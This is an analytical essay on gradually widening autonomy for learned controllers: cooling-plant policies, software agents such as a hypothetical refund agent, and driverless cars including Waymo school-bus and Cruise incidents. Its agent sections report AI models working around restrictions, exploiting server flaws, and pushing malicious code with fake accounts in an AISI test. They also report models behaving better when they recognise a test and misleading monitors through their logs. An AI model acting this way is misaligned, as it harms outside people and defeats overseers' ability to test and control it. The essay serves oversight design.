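In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deployed a control policy in a working Chinese data centre without using a simulation. They trained the policy on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms and inspected its outputs in open loop. The data centre's operator then let the policy control four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, later six, and finally all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the policy improved the cooling units' energy efficiency by 14 to 21% without breaking a temperature limit.

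Starting with four units limited the harm a bad policy could do, but it may also have hidden the policy's faults. If those four had cooled too little, the conventional controllers on the other units could have made up for it. Only the later tests could show how the room behaved with no conventional controllers to compensate.

Evidence of this kind is still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. *LC-Opt* (2025), which introduces a simulator for liquid cooling, describes plans to move from simulation to a small physical test plant, then to shadow mode, and then to supervised control of non-critical equipment.

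### How much evidence a fallback can replace

The JSR trial was too short to establish safety by itself. By the rule of three, 840 hours without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures happen less than once every 280 hours. But engineers can combine the trial's results with what they know about the interlocks.

If the interlocks never had to act during the trial, then with 95% confidence the policy triggers them less than once every 280 hours on average. If they also fail one time in 1,000 when needed, a dangerous failure should happen less than once every 280,000 hours, or 32 years, on average. Showing this without counting on the interlocks would take 840,000 hours, or 96 years, of operation without a dangerous failure, so relying on them cuts the required operating time by 99.9%.

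The benefit of the fallback depends on how often the policy needs it. If an interlock fails one time in 1,000 and human operators trigger it once a year, it will fail about once in 1,000 years. If a new policy triggers it every day, it will fail about once every 2.7 years. Engineers therefore still need a trial, but they can count how often the fallback acts, which takes much less time than waiting for accidents. Yokogawa reports no problems in the year-long trial but does not say how often the fallback acted.

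The interlocks must also cover faults that the policy causes, because a failure rate of one in 1,000 applies only to dangers that the designers included.

### A limit that holds while the equipment wears out

Even a perfect limit on temperature can't correct an objective that leaves out something important, such as wear on the equipment. Suppose a policy is scored on saving energy while keeping the water below 45°F. It learns to save a little by switching a chiller off whenever demand dips. The old controller started the chiller twice a day, but the policy starts it 12 times. That is the most allowed under a rule like the one in Luo and colleagues' trial, which let chillers turn on and off no more than once every two hours.

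Now suppose that the compressor lasts for 20,000 starts and costs $40,000 to replace, so each start costs $2 in wear.

| | Old controller | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starts per day | 2 | 12 |
| Compressor life | 27 years | 4.6 years |
| Cost of wear per day | $4 | $24 |

If the policy saves $15 of electricity a day, the plant loses $5 a day overall, even though every temperature reading is within bounds and the energy report shows a saving. A three-month trial would use up only about 5% of the compressor's life, so it would probably end before anything broke. The problem could also go unnoticed in an advisory stage, because operators might refuse to restart the chiller so often.

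Luo and colleagues avoided some of this risk by letting hand-written rules decide how many chillers to run. In Zhan and colleagues' data centre, the policy's objective covered fan speeds, valve openings and temperatures, but not wear. In a two-day comparison, the old controller kept several fans at an almost constant speed, while the policy adjusted them throughout. The software averaged the policy's last five outputs to smooth these changes, which may have reduced the wear. The published results cover energy and temperature, so they don't show whether the fans will need replacing sooner.

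Engineers can add the cost of wear to the objective once they know about it. They can find out before a breakdown if they count starts, fan adjustments and valve movements during a trial.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching rapidly between the advanced controller and its fallback can also damage equipment. A common remedy is to require a clear margin of safety before the advanced controller takes over again.

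### Why plants suit this approach

Cooling systems usually change slowly enough for software to check an action and for a person to intervene. Google's system makes a decision every five minutes, in which time a car at 25 mph would travel more than 3 kilometres. A cooling plant also has a known safe fallback in its old controller, which has already run it for years. Its main limits concern temperature, pressure and flow, which sensors can measure directly.

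Some plants lack these advantages, and so do cars. A chemical reaction that produces its own heat can speed up faster than operators can respond, and shutting down a pump may remove the cooling the reaction needs. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be in more danger than one that keeps moving, and no sensor can directly measure whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

A fallback can work in a fast system if there is a simple way to escape danger. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16, which dropped from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This one manoeuvre is enough to avoid the ground because the ground doesn't move and the system carries a map of it. A related system for avoiding other aircraft has to consider nine manoeuvres.

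The designers also had to stop the system from intervening too early. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off, so the designers made it act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. This is reasonable when the obstacle is a mountain, but a pedestrian can change direction in that time.

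## Software agents: test environments, approvals and wider permissions

A software agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. An agent that needs permission to issue a refund can pause overnight without danger, whereas a car can't stop in the middle of a junction to wait for permission to turn. Developers can therefore supervise an agent one action at a time. They can also widen its permission level, the set of actions it may take without a person's approval, in smaller steps than they could with a car.

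People who would treat agents like cars propose roughly this sequence:

1. In a test environment, the agent acts on copies of real systems, as in simulation.
2. With logged proposals, it reads real requests and records what it would do while staff do the work, as in shadow mode.
3. With approval of each action, it acts on real systems, but only after a person agrees to every step.
4. With approval by class, it takes some kinds of action alone and asks about the rest.
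5. With autonomy and audit, it acts alone and people check some of its work afterwards.

The argument for the sequence is even stronger for agents in one respect, because someone who approves actions can stop a mistake before it has any effect, while a safety driver has to correct one that the car is already making.

### Three versions of the sequence

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, names five levels after the user's role. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent does most of the planning. An approver is involved only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential, and an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

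The essay treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision separate from its ability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. It proposes that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may run. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the model, the tools or the setting.

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a more automatic scheme in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. Software scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions and adjusts its permissions to match.

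| Tier | Permissions | Score for promotion into the tier | Score for demotion out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | Read and list only | Every agent starts here | |
| Supervised | Can also write; a person approves high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
| Trusted | Can execute and modify; software flags anomalies for review | 76 | 71 |
| Autonomous | Full access; people audit afterwards | 96 | 91 |

Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. It must sustain a good score to be promoted, but it is demoted immediately if its safety score falls below a separate floor. The gap between the two thresholds keeps an agent from moving repeatedly between tiers.

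Accuracy has no such floor and makes up only a quarter of the score. An agent that gets 7 of its last 50 tasks wrong (86% accuracy) but scores 100 on everything else has a total of 96.5, enough for full autonomy. AWS offers these weights as a starting point, and a company whose agent handles money could add a floor for accuracy. Fifty actions is also a small sample, because an agent that makes a serious mistake once in 100 actions has a 61% chance of making none in 50.

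*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) puts a separate program, called a governor, between the agent and its tools. The governor checks each proposed action against written rules and the evidence those rules require, then allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a person. To introduce the governor, a company would first observe and log the agent's actions, then run the governor in shadow mode, then enforce the clearest rules, and finally enforce the rules broadly.

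The shadow phase tests the governor rather than the agent. The governor computes its decisions but blocks nothing, so the agent's actions still take effect. A company that wants to test a new agent safely has to hold back the agent's actions as well.

### A refund agent at each level

Imagine that an online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day. Its new agent reads each customer's message, checks the order and the delivery record, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to staff. The shop might set rules like these (all the numbers are invented):

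| Level | What the agent may do | Gate to the next level | Rule for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Refund imaginary customers | 2,000 old cases with no payment to the wrong person, and no forbidden action in 300 attempts to trick it | Back to development after any forbidden action |
| Logged proposals | Read real requests and record a decision | Two weeks in which independent reviewers find fewer than 1% of proposals wrong | Back to testing if a proposal would expose another customer's data |
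| Approval of each action | Prepare real refunds for staff to approve | 3,000 refunds with fewer than 0.5% wrong on audit, while staff catch 90% of planted errors | Back to proposals if staff reject more than 3% in a week |
| Approval by class | Refund lost parcels up to $50 alone and ask about everything else | Three months with fewer than 0.5% wrong in every class | A class goes back to approval if its audited error rate passes 1% |
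| Autonomy with audit | Refund up to $500 alone, while staff check 5% of refunds | None | Back to approval by class after a serious error or a change of model |

The test environment finds technical faults well. For example, if the payment system is slow to respond, the agent might assume that the payment failed and pay twice. Engineers can test for this by making a simulated payment system stall 1,000 times. But the tests can miss lies from real customers that the engineers didn't think to simulate.

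Logging the agent's proposals while staff handle the cases tests it on real customers, who send blurred photographs and lie more convincingly than simulated ones. But, as usual in shadow mode, the agent's proposals don't affect what happens next. If the agent would have asked for a photograph and the member of staff didn't, the log has no photograph and can't show what the agent would have decided after seeing it.

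Customers also can't react to the agent's decisions until it starts paying claims. Suppose the shop gets 10 false claims a day for lost parcels, worth $40 each, and the agent would accept all of them. From the log, the shop would estimate a loss of $400 a day. Once the agent is paying claims, people may learn that the shop pays without checking. If false claims rise to 200 a day, the shop loses $8,000 a day.

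Approving each action would start to reveal this problem, but at a minute per request it would take almost 17 hours of staff time a day. The shop therefore has a strong reason to move on to approval by class, which reserves staff for the difficult cases and limits the loss from any single mistake to $50.

An agent like this can build up a record much faster than a car can. By the rule of three, 3,000 refunds without an error would show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong, and the shop would process that many in three days. A sample that size is enough to measure common mistakes, but not to rule out a rare disaster such as sending one customer the details of all the others.

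### Actions that nobody listed

All these gates depend on the shop knowing which actions to test and forbid. An agent with 20 tools can call them in about 10 trillion different sequences of 10 steps, even without counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Steps that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. An agent that may refund at most $50 at a time could pay a false $200 claim in four refunds of $50.

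The AI company Anthropic has published real cases of models getting round a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on real websites and systems:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form that it should not have submitted;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
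- using link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged the impact to be minimal. The link shorteners are an example of why lists of forbidden actions fail, because few people would think to forbid something as ordinary as opening a shortened link.

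The tasks were ordinary too, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). In most cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the cases, but notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

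This persistence is hard to remove because it is also useful. In the Knight Institute's essay, an agent at the highest level keeps trying new approaches until it gets past whatever is blocking it. A developer who promotes agents for finishing more tasks at the lower levels may therefore be selecting the ones most likely to get around a restriction later.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues send any action that matches no rule to a person. In their 60,000 synthetic test cases, the full system never wrongly allowed an action, but without this safeguard it wrongly allowed one in 13% of cases. The safeguard doesn't help if a harmful action matches a rule that permits it, as the four $50 payments would. A monthly limit for each customer would stop those payments, but someone has to foresee the need for it.

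### Approving by habit

Sending more actions to people for approval creates a problem that safety drivers also have. When a system is reliable, its supervisor has little reason to pay attention. If one proposal in 2,000 is wrong and a reviewer handles 400 a day, a wrong one comes up about once a week, and the reviewer gets into the habit of clicking "approve" on the rest.

In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani calls this approval fatigue. People who are tired of requests can end up giving an agent much wider access than it needs, which he calls "permission laundering".

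Osmani also cites Anthropic's data on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users with about 750 sessions were more likely to let it act without approval than users with fewer than 50, but they also interrupted it more often. On some of the hardest tasks, the agent paused for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

These figures could reflect good or bad supervision. Experienced users may have learned which steps are safe to ignore and step in when it matters. They may also have become complacent, or people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would need to know what share of harmful actions each group stopped.

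Badly chosen rules make the problem worse. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues asked two people to judge 150 constructed cases, such as software changes and data transfers. Their governor sent 50 for review, and both people would simply have allowed 30 of those. It made no dangerous errors on this set, but the researchers warn that a team with too many reviews may start to approve mechanically or bypass the governor.

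Habitual approval can also distort the score that decides an agent's permissions. In the AWS scheme, the rate at which people reject proposals caps the safety score, so a rejection rate of 30% limits it to 70. Suppose 20% of an agent's proposals are unsafe. Careful reviewers who reject all of these would cap the score at 80. If they stop reading carefully and reject only a quarter of the unsafe proposals, the cap rises to 95, and the agent could gain permissions because its supervision got worse.

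The refund shop tries to prevent this by planting errors among the requests and counting how many its staff catch. AWS already checks an agent by mixing test cases with known answers into its real work, and the same technique would work on reviewers.

### When the model changes

An update can make part of an agent's record out of date, as it can for driving software. AWS gives the example of an agent that is accurate on Monday but makes things up on Tuesday after an update.

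In its scheme, any change to an agent's instructions, configuration or tools triggers a new round of tests, and one unauthorised action in a test designed to trick the agent blocks the release. This works well for faults the tests cover. A shop that rents its model from another company also needs to know when that company changes the model, or to insist on a fixed version.

*Governed Capability Evolution* tested the effect of such checks on a simulated robot arm that received six rounds of upgrades. When the researchers installed each new version immediately, the arm completed 73% of its tasks, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. With tests, a shadow stage and a gate before each activation, it completed 67% of its tasks and had no unsafe activations.

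Rolling back to the old version worked in 80% of the cases where behaviour drifted after activation. A shop could probably restore an old refund agent more reliably than that, but it might not recover the money the new one had already paid out.

### A test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, itself affected real people. AISI was measuring how well models could attack a simulated computer network, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their usual safeguards.

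AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, was responsible for nine of the 10, out of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It also created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

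The unauthorised activity took place between 25 and 28 July, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. Until then, what AISI had set up as a test was in effect autonomous operation on the open internet.

The programmer Simon Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given that internet access was on and the safeguards were off. AISI urges caution because its test design contributed to what happened. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary products misbehave. It is still good evidence that a test environment needs its own limits.

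#### Telling the model that the target was real

During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If that was an honest mistake, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the episode in a fully simulated environment and adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

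Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay. When the researchers asked it about the same situation separately, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

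A developer therefore can't use an agent's answers about the rules to decide whether it is ready for the next stage, and has to test it by letting it act. The refund agent might correctly answer that it must never pay the same claim twice, then pay one twice at the end of a long and difficult case.

Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that an agent's bad reasoning can mislead a monitor. If the agent writes in its log that a target is only simulated, software that reads the log may treat the claim as true. This weakens autonomy with audit in particular, because the log may be the main thing the auditor sees.

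#### Connections that nobody intended

AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, but a test can also be connected by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was told that a partner's test environment had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the environment to the internet.

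Even a very thorough audit can find a case months too late to prevent it. The first search in Anthropic's audit covered about 141,000 records and identified three cases, but missed a set of records that also had internet access. The fourth case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records then found nothing else as serious.

### When a model recognises a test

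A test predicts an agent's behaviour only if the agent behaves the same way outside it. Suppose a model never breaks the rules when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of its tests. Then

rate of rule-breaking in tests = (1 − r) × rate in real use

If a model breaks the rules in 2% of real tasks, but detects 90% of its tests and follows the rules in those, the tests will show a violation rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the real rate. A safety driver who catches 90% of failures lowers the recorded failure rate by the same proportion, but the reduction from test detection ends when testing does, and the model then breaks the rules at the full 2% rate.

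Developers have measured such recognition in several models. Anthropic's October 2025 report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes, said that in all three scenarios of one set of tests, the model clearly stated that it was being tested. Anthropic decided not to publish the full results because it was not confident that they represented behaviour in real situations.

According to Upstox, a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test, an effect Anthropic called moderate. Anthropic said it could still find important problems because it also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot deployments.

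By October 2026, some results were unusable because models recognised that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than Mythos 5, never attacked in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it reasoned more often that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. XenoSpectrum describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about why the models were cautious. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious only because they recognised the test.

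Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse, as Mythos 5 did when it treated real people as part of an exercise. Whether the belief improves or worsens behavior may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. A model has a reason to be careful if it thinks its conduct is being checked, but it may assume it is allowed to attack every target if it thinks the test measures its skill at attacking.

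Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. It makes sense to be more sceptical of good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised.

### Limiting what a mistake can do

Supporters of the sequence can accept most of these objections and still keep the levels, if they also limit the damage an agent can do at each level.

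#### Sealed test environments

AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and Anthropic suspended live access in all its internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes software that monitors for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. The software blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is adding real-time monitoring and more precise network controls, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

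Anthropic's recent checks suggest that sealing off test environments can work. In tests that used its own sandbox tools, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside systems. Models exploited various configuration errors but compromised nothing outside the sandbox.

But a sealed environment is less realistic. Its websites are copies and its customers are scripts, so a capable model may more easily recognise it as a test. Logged proposals can restore some realism, because the agent reads real requests but still can't act on them.

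#### Reversible actions

The refund shop could hold every payment for a few days before releasing it. Suppose a new model issues 2% of its refunds in error. Staff who check 50 of each day's 1,000 refunds have a 64% chance of finding at least one error on the first day, and a 95% chance within three days. With a three-day hold, the shop would probably notice the problem before it lost any money. AWS similarly saves the state of a system before each action so that operators can restore it.

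Osmani recommends asking how quickly people will know that an agent is wrong and how cleanly they can undo its work. People can quickly spot a mistake in a held payment and cleanly undo it, but they can't take back a customer's address once the agent has sent it to a stranger. The shop should keep requiring approval for messages that contain personal data, even if the agent's record on refunds is excellent.

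#### Permissions set for each action

The shop can give the agent different levels of permission for different tasks. The agent could refund lost parcels alone, prepare larger refunds for approval, and have no access to the tool that closes accounts. This also makes staff less likely to approve requests out of habit, because they receive fewer requests and a larger share of them need thought.

In the AWS scheme, a separate program enforces these limits, so they hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. The agent's list of tools includes only those it may use. If it passes work to another agent, both work at the lower of their two permission levels, which stops an agent on probation from using a trusted agent's access.

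### Whether a record at one level predicts the next

The three published versions of the sequence don't yet answer this question. The Knight Institute's essay is a proposal, AWS describes a design without reporting results, and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues used synthetic or constructed cases.

The essay suggests choosing a level by what it calls assisted evaluation. Testers first give the agent no help, then increase the user's involvement until the agent reaches a target success rate. This finds the least help the agent needs to finish its work. The least supervision it needs to avoid harm could be quite different, since an agent that gets round every obstacle would do very well in such a test.

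The refund shop could get better evidence with an experiment. When the agent qualifies to handle lost parcels alone, the shop would write down the error rate it expects, based on the agent's record under approval. It would then assign eligible requests at random, so that half of the refunds need staff approval and the agent pays the other half alone. Auditors would check every refund without knowing which group it belongs to, and the agent shouldn't be able to tell the groups apart before it decides.

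In the approved group, the auditors would judge both the agent's proposal and the final decision. If the proposals are about as accurate as the refunds the agent pays alone, the agent's record under approval is a good guide to its record without approval. The difference between the proposals and the final decisions shows how much the staff corrected.

The shop would need about 2,300 refunds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 1% to 2%. If 300 requests a day qualify, the experiment would take about 15 days. The shop could repeat it in a later month to see whether dishonest customers had learned to exploit the agent.

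One accurate forecast could be luck, so the shop would need to repeat the experiment for several versions of the model and several classes of action. It would still cover only fairly common errors. If the agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 refunds, a sample of 4,600 has less than a 5% chance of including one, so the shop would still have to rely on limits on the agent's actions to protect customers from such mistakes.

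## Failures that appeared only after full release

Some faults have appeared only after full release, when the policy had passed its last check and thousands of cars were on the road. The best-documented recent case concerns how Waymo's cars behave around school buses.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, swings out. In August 2025, a Waymo software release changed how the company's cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses. With the new predictions, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was holding the bus up, and drive the car past the stop arm. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

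The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. The same day in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. A media report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

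Cameras on school buses in Austin were recording more cases. Austin ISD's lawyers counted 19 since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), including one in which a student was still in the road.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and sent out a fix in steps between 5 and 17 November. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some cars had not yet received the new software. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined, saying its fixes were sufficient. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

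The district reported another violation on 1 December, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025). It then lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

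One of the January cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus before any other vehicle did. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The November fix may have worked as intended, since the car stopped before the assistant gave it the wrong answer.

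#### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the recall fix, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

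The statement that "most" incidents came after the fix is hard to interpret without knowing how long each period was. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period after it could be as long as a year. Suppose there were 12 incidents in those nine weeks and 18 in the next 40 school weeks. Then 60% would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because NHTSA has kept the total confidential.

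Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. The months since March include the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation. Austin has cameras on all its buses, but elsewhere a driverless car could pass a bus without cameras and leave no public record.

### Which earlier stage could have caught it

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo about its simulations and tests, and how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*). The recall report doesn't describe how Waymo tested the August release, so what follows is inference.

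Simulation could have caught the original fault. Engineers could have run the old and new releases through the same scene and seen the old one wait while the new one drove off. But a test that ended as soon as the car stopped for the bus would have passed both releases, because the error came afterwards.

Shadow mode also suits this fault unusually well. A stopped bus stays where it is while the car waits, so the recording remains valid until the new release calls for the car to move, and the disagreement with the old release would be obvious. The fault may have been missed because of the time of year. Austin's school year began on 19 August, the day before the release date, so any shadow or supervised miles from the preceding weeks would have included few school buses. Recordings from the spring would have filled that gap.

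A safety driver would probably have noticed the car setting off past a stop arm, but only if the situation that triggered the error came up during supervised driving. The 12 citations came in about seven weeks, during which the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile supervised phase had about a 4% chance of including a cited violation. Citations miss some cases, but even at five times that rate, the chance would be only about 19%.

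The four-hour test with real buses was also too small to rule out rare failures. Even 100 correct stops would have been compatible with a failure in 3% of encounters.

None of these tests would have exposed the remote assistant's mistake, because they cover only the driving software. Waymo could look for such mistakes by sending its assistants recorded scenes with known answers, much as the refund shop plants errors for its staff to find. When a car has stopped for a possible school bus, Waymo could also get a second opinion before the car passes it.

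Some of the incidents may be unrelated to the August release. Atlanta's schools counted nine since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026), and any that happened before the release must have had another cause. Violations can continue for other reasons even if a fix for one cause works.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a fault that was hard to find in ordinary driving. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

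Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to move the car out of traffic, which is usually sensible after a minor crash. The pedestrian's legs were in view of one camera, but the software was no longer tracking her as a person.

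A developer could simulate thousands of collisions without placing a person under the car. Supervised driving was also unlikely to reveal the fault, because a safety driver would normally take over at the first impact, before the software could pull over. Waymo's counterfactual simulations had a related gap because they left out second impacts. These are inferences, but they suggest that developers need to test what a car does after a crash separately from how well it avoids one.

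When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated in its filing that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a 50,000-mile test phase would have had a 0.5% chance of including such a crash.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October 2023, but left in place its permit to test with safety drivers. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's staff tried to show officials a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it, and the staff did not tell them about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operation across the country two days after the suspension, and General Motors stopped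 funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A regulator can send a company back to an earlier stage only if it knows what happened. The car's second movement was the most important fact about the crash, and the DMV depended on Cruise to report it.

### When many cars fail together

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A month earlier, Waymo had recorded five such events in one day in Phoenix, where its cars drove past ramp closure signs.

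People misread cones too, but usually for different reasons at different times. Suppose 50 drivers pass each construction zone and each has an independent 1% chance of driving into it. The average is half an error per zone, and fewer than one zone in a million would have seven errors. If 50 cars instead share a policy that misreads 1% of layouts, the average is still half an error per zone, but all 50 cars make the error at one zone in a hundred and none do at the other 99. The crash rate per mile would be the same in both cases, but emergency services would find the second much harder to deal with.

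Cars can also fail together when many of them need remote help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening. In a post a few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up and some had to wait.

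An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A fleet of 1,000 cars has 20 remote assistants, who take 30 seconds over each request and so can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour. That makes about 17 requests a minute, which the assistants handle easily. In a power cut, each car drives for only six minutes before it needs to ask again. The assistants can still release only 40 cars a minute, so

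cars moving = 40 × 6 = 240

cars waiting = 1,000 − 240 = 760

average wait = 760 ÷ 40 = 19 minutes

A test with one car would show a 30-second pause. Engineers could find this fault before release by simulating the whole fleet and its support staff during a power cut, but not by testing the driving policy more thoroughly.

### Why a 1% canary misses a weekly fault

A canary release is supposed to catch faults like these before they reach every car. The chance that it sees none is

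exp(−share of the fleet × weekly rate in the whole fleet × weeks)

Suppose the whole fleet would meet a fault once a week on average. With 1% of the cars, the canary will meet it once every 100 weeks. This table shows how the result depends on the size of the canary:

| Share of the fleet | Chance of seeing the fault in four weeks | Time needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 300 weeks |
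| 10% | 33% | 30 weeks |
| 50% | 86% | 6 weeks |

Austin's buses recorded 1.5 violations a week. If Waymo had given the August release to only 1% of its Austin cars, the district could have expected one violation every 67 weeks, and a four-week canary release would have had a 94% chance of producing none.

A small canary is still useful. If a fault affects each car about once a month, it will appear about once a day among 30 cars, and developers can catch it before the software reaches the other 2,970 cars in a fleet of 3,000. Developers can also choose where the canary cars drive. A school-bus fault that would occur once a week across the full fleet has a 4% chance of appearing in the canary within four weeks. That chance would rise to 55% if the canary cars encountered stopped school buses 20 times as often as the rest of the fleet.

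But careful routing doesn't help with faults that depend on the number of cars. Ten cars in the power-cut example would make fewer than two requests a minute, so no queue would form.

### Monitoring, rollback and demotion

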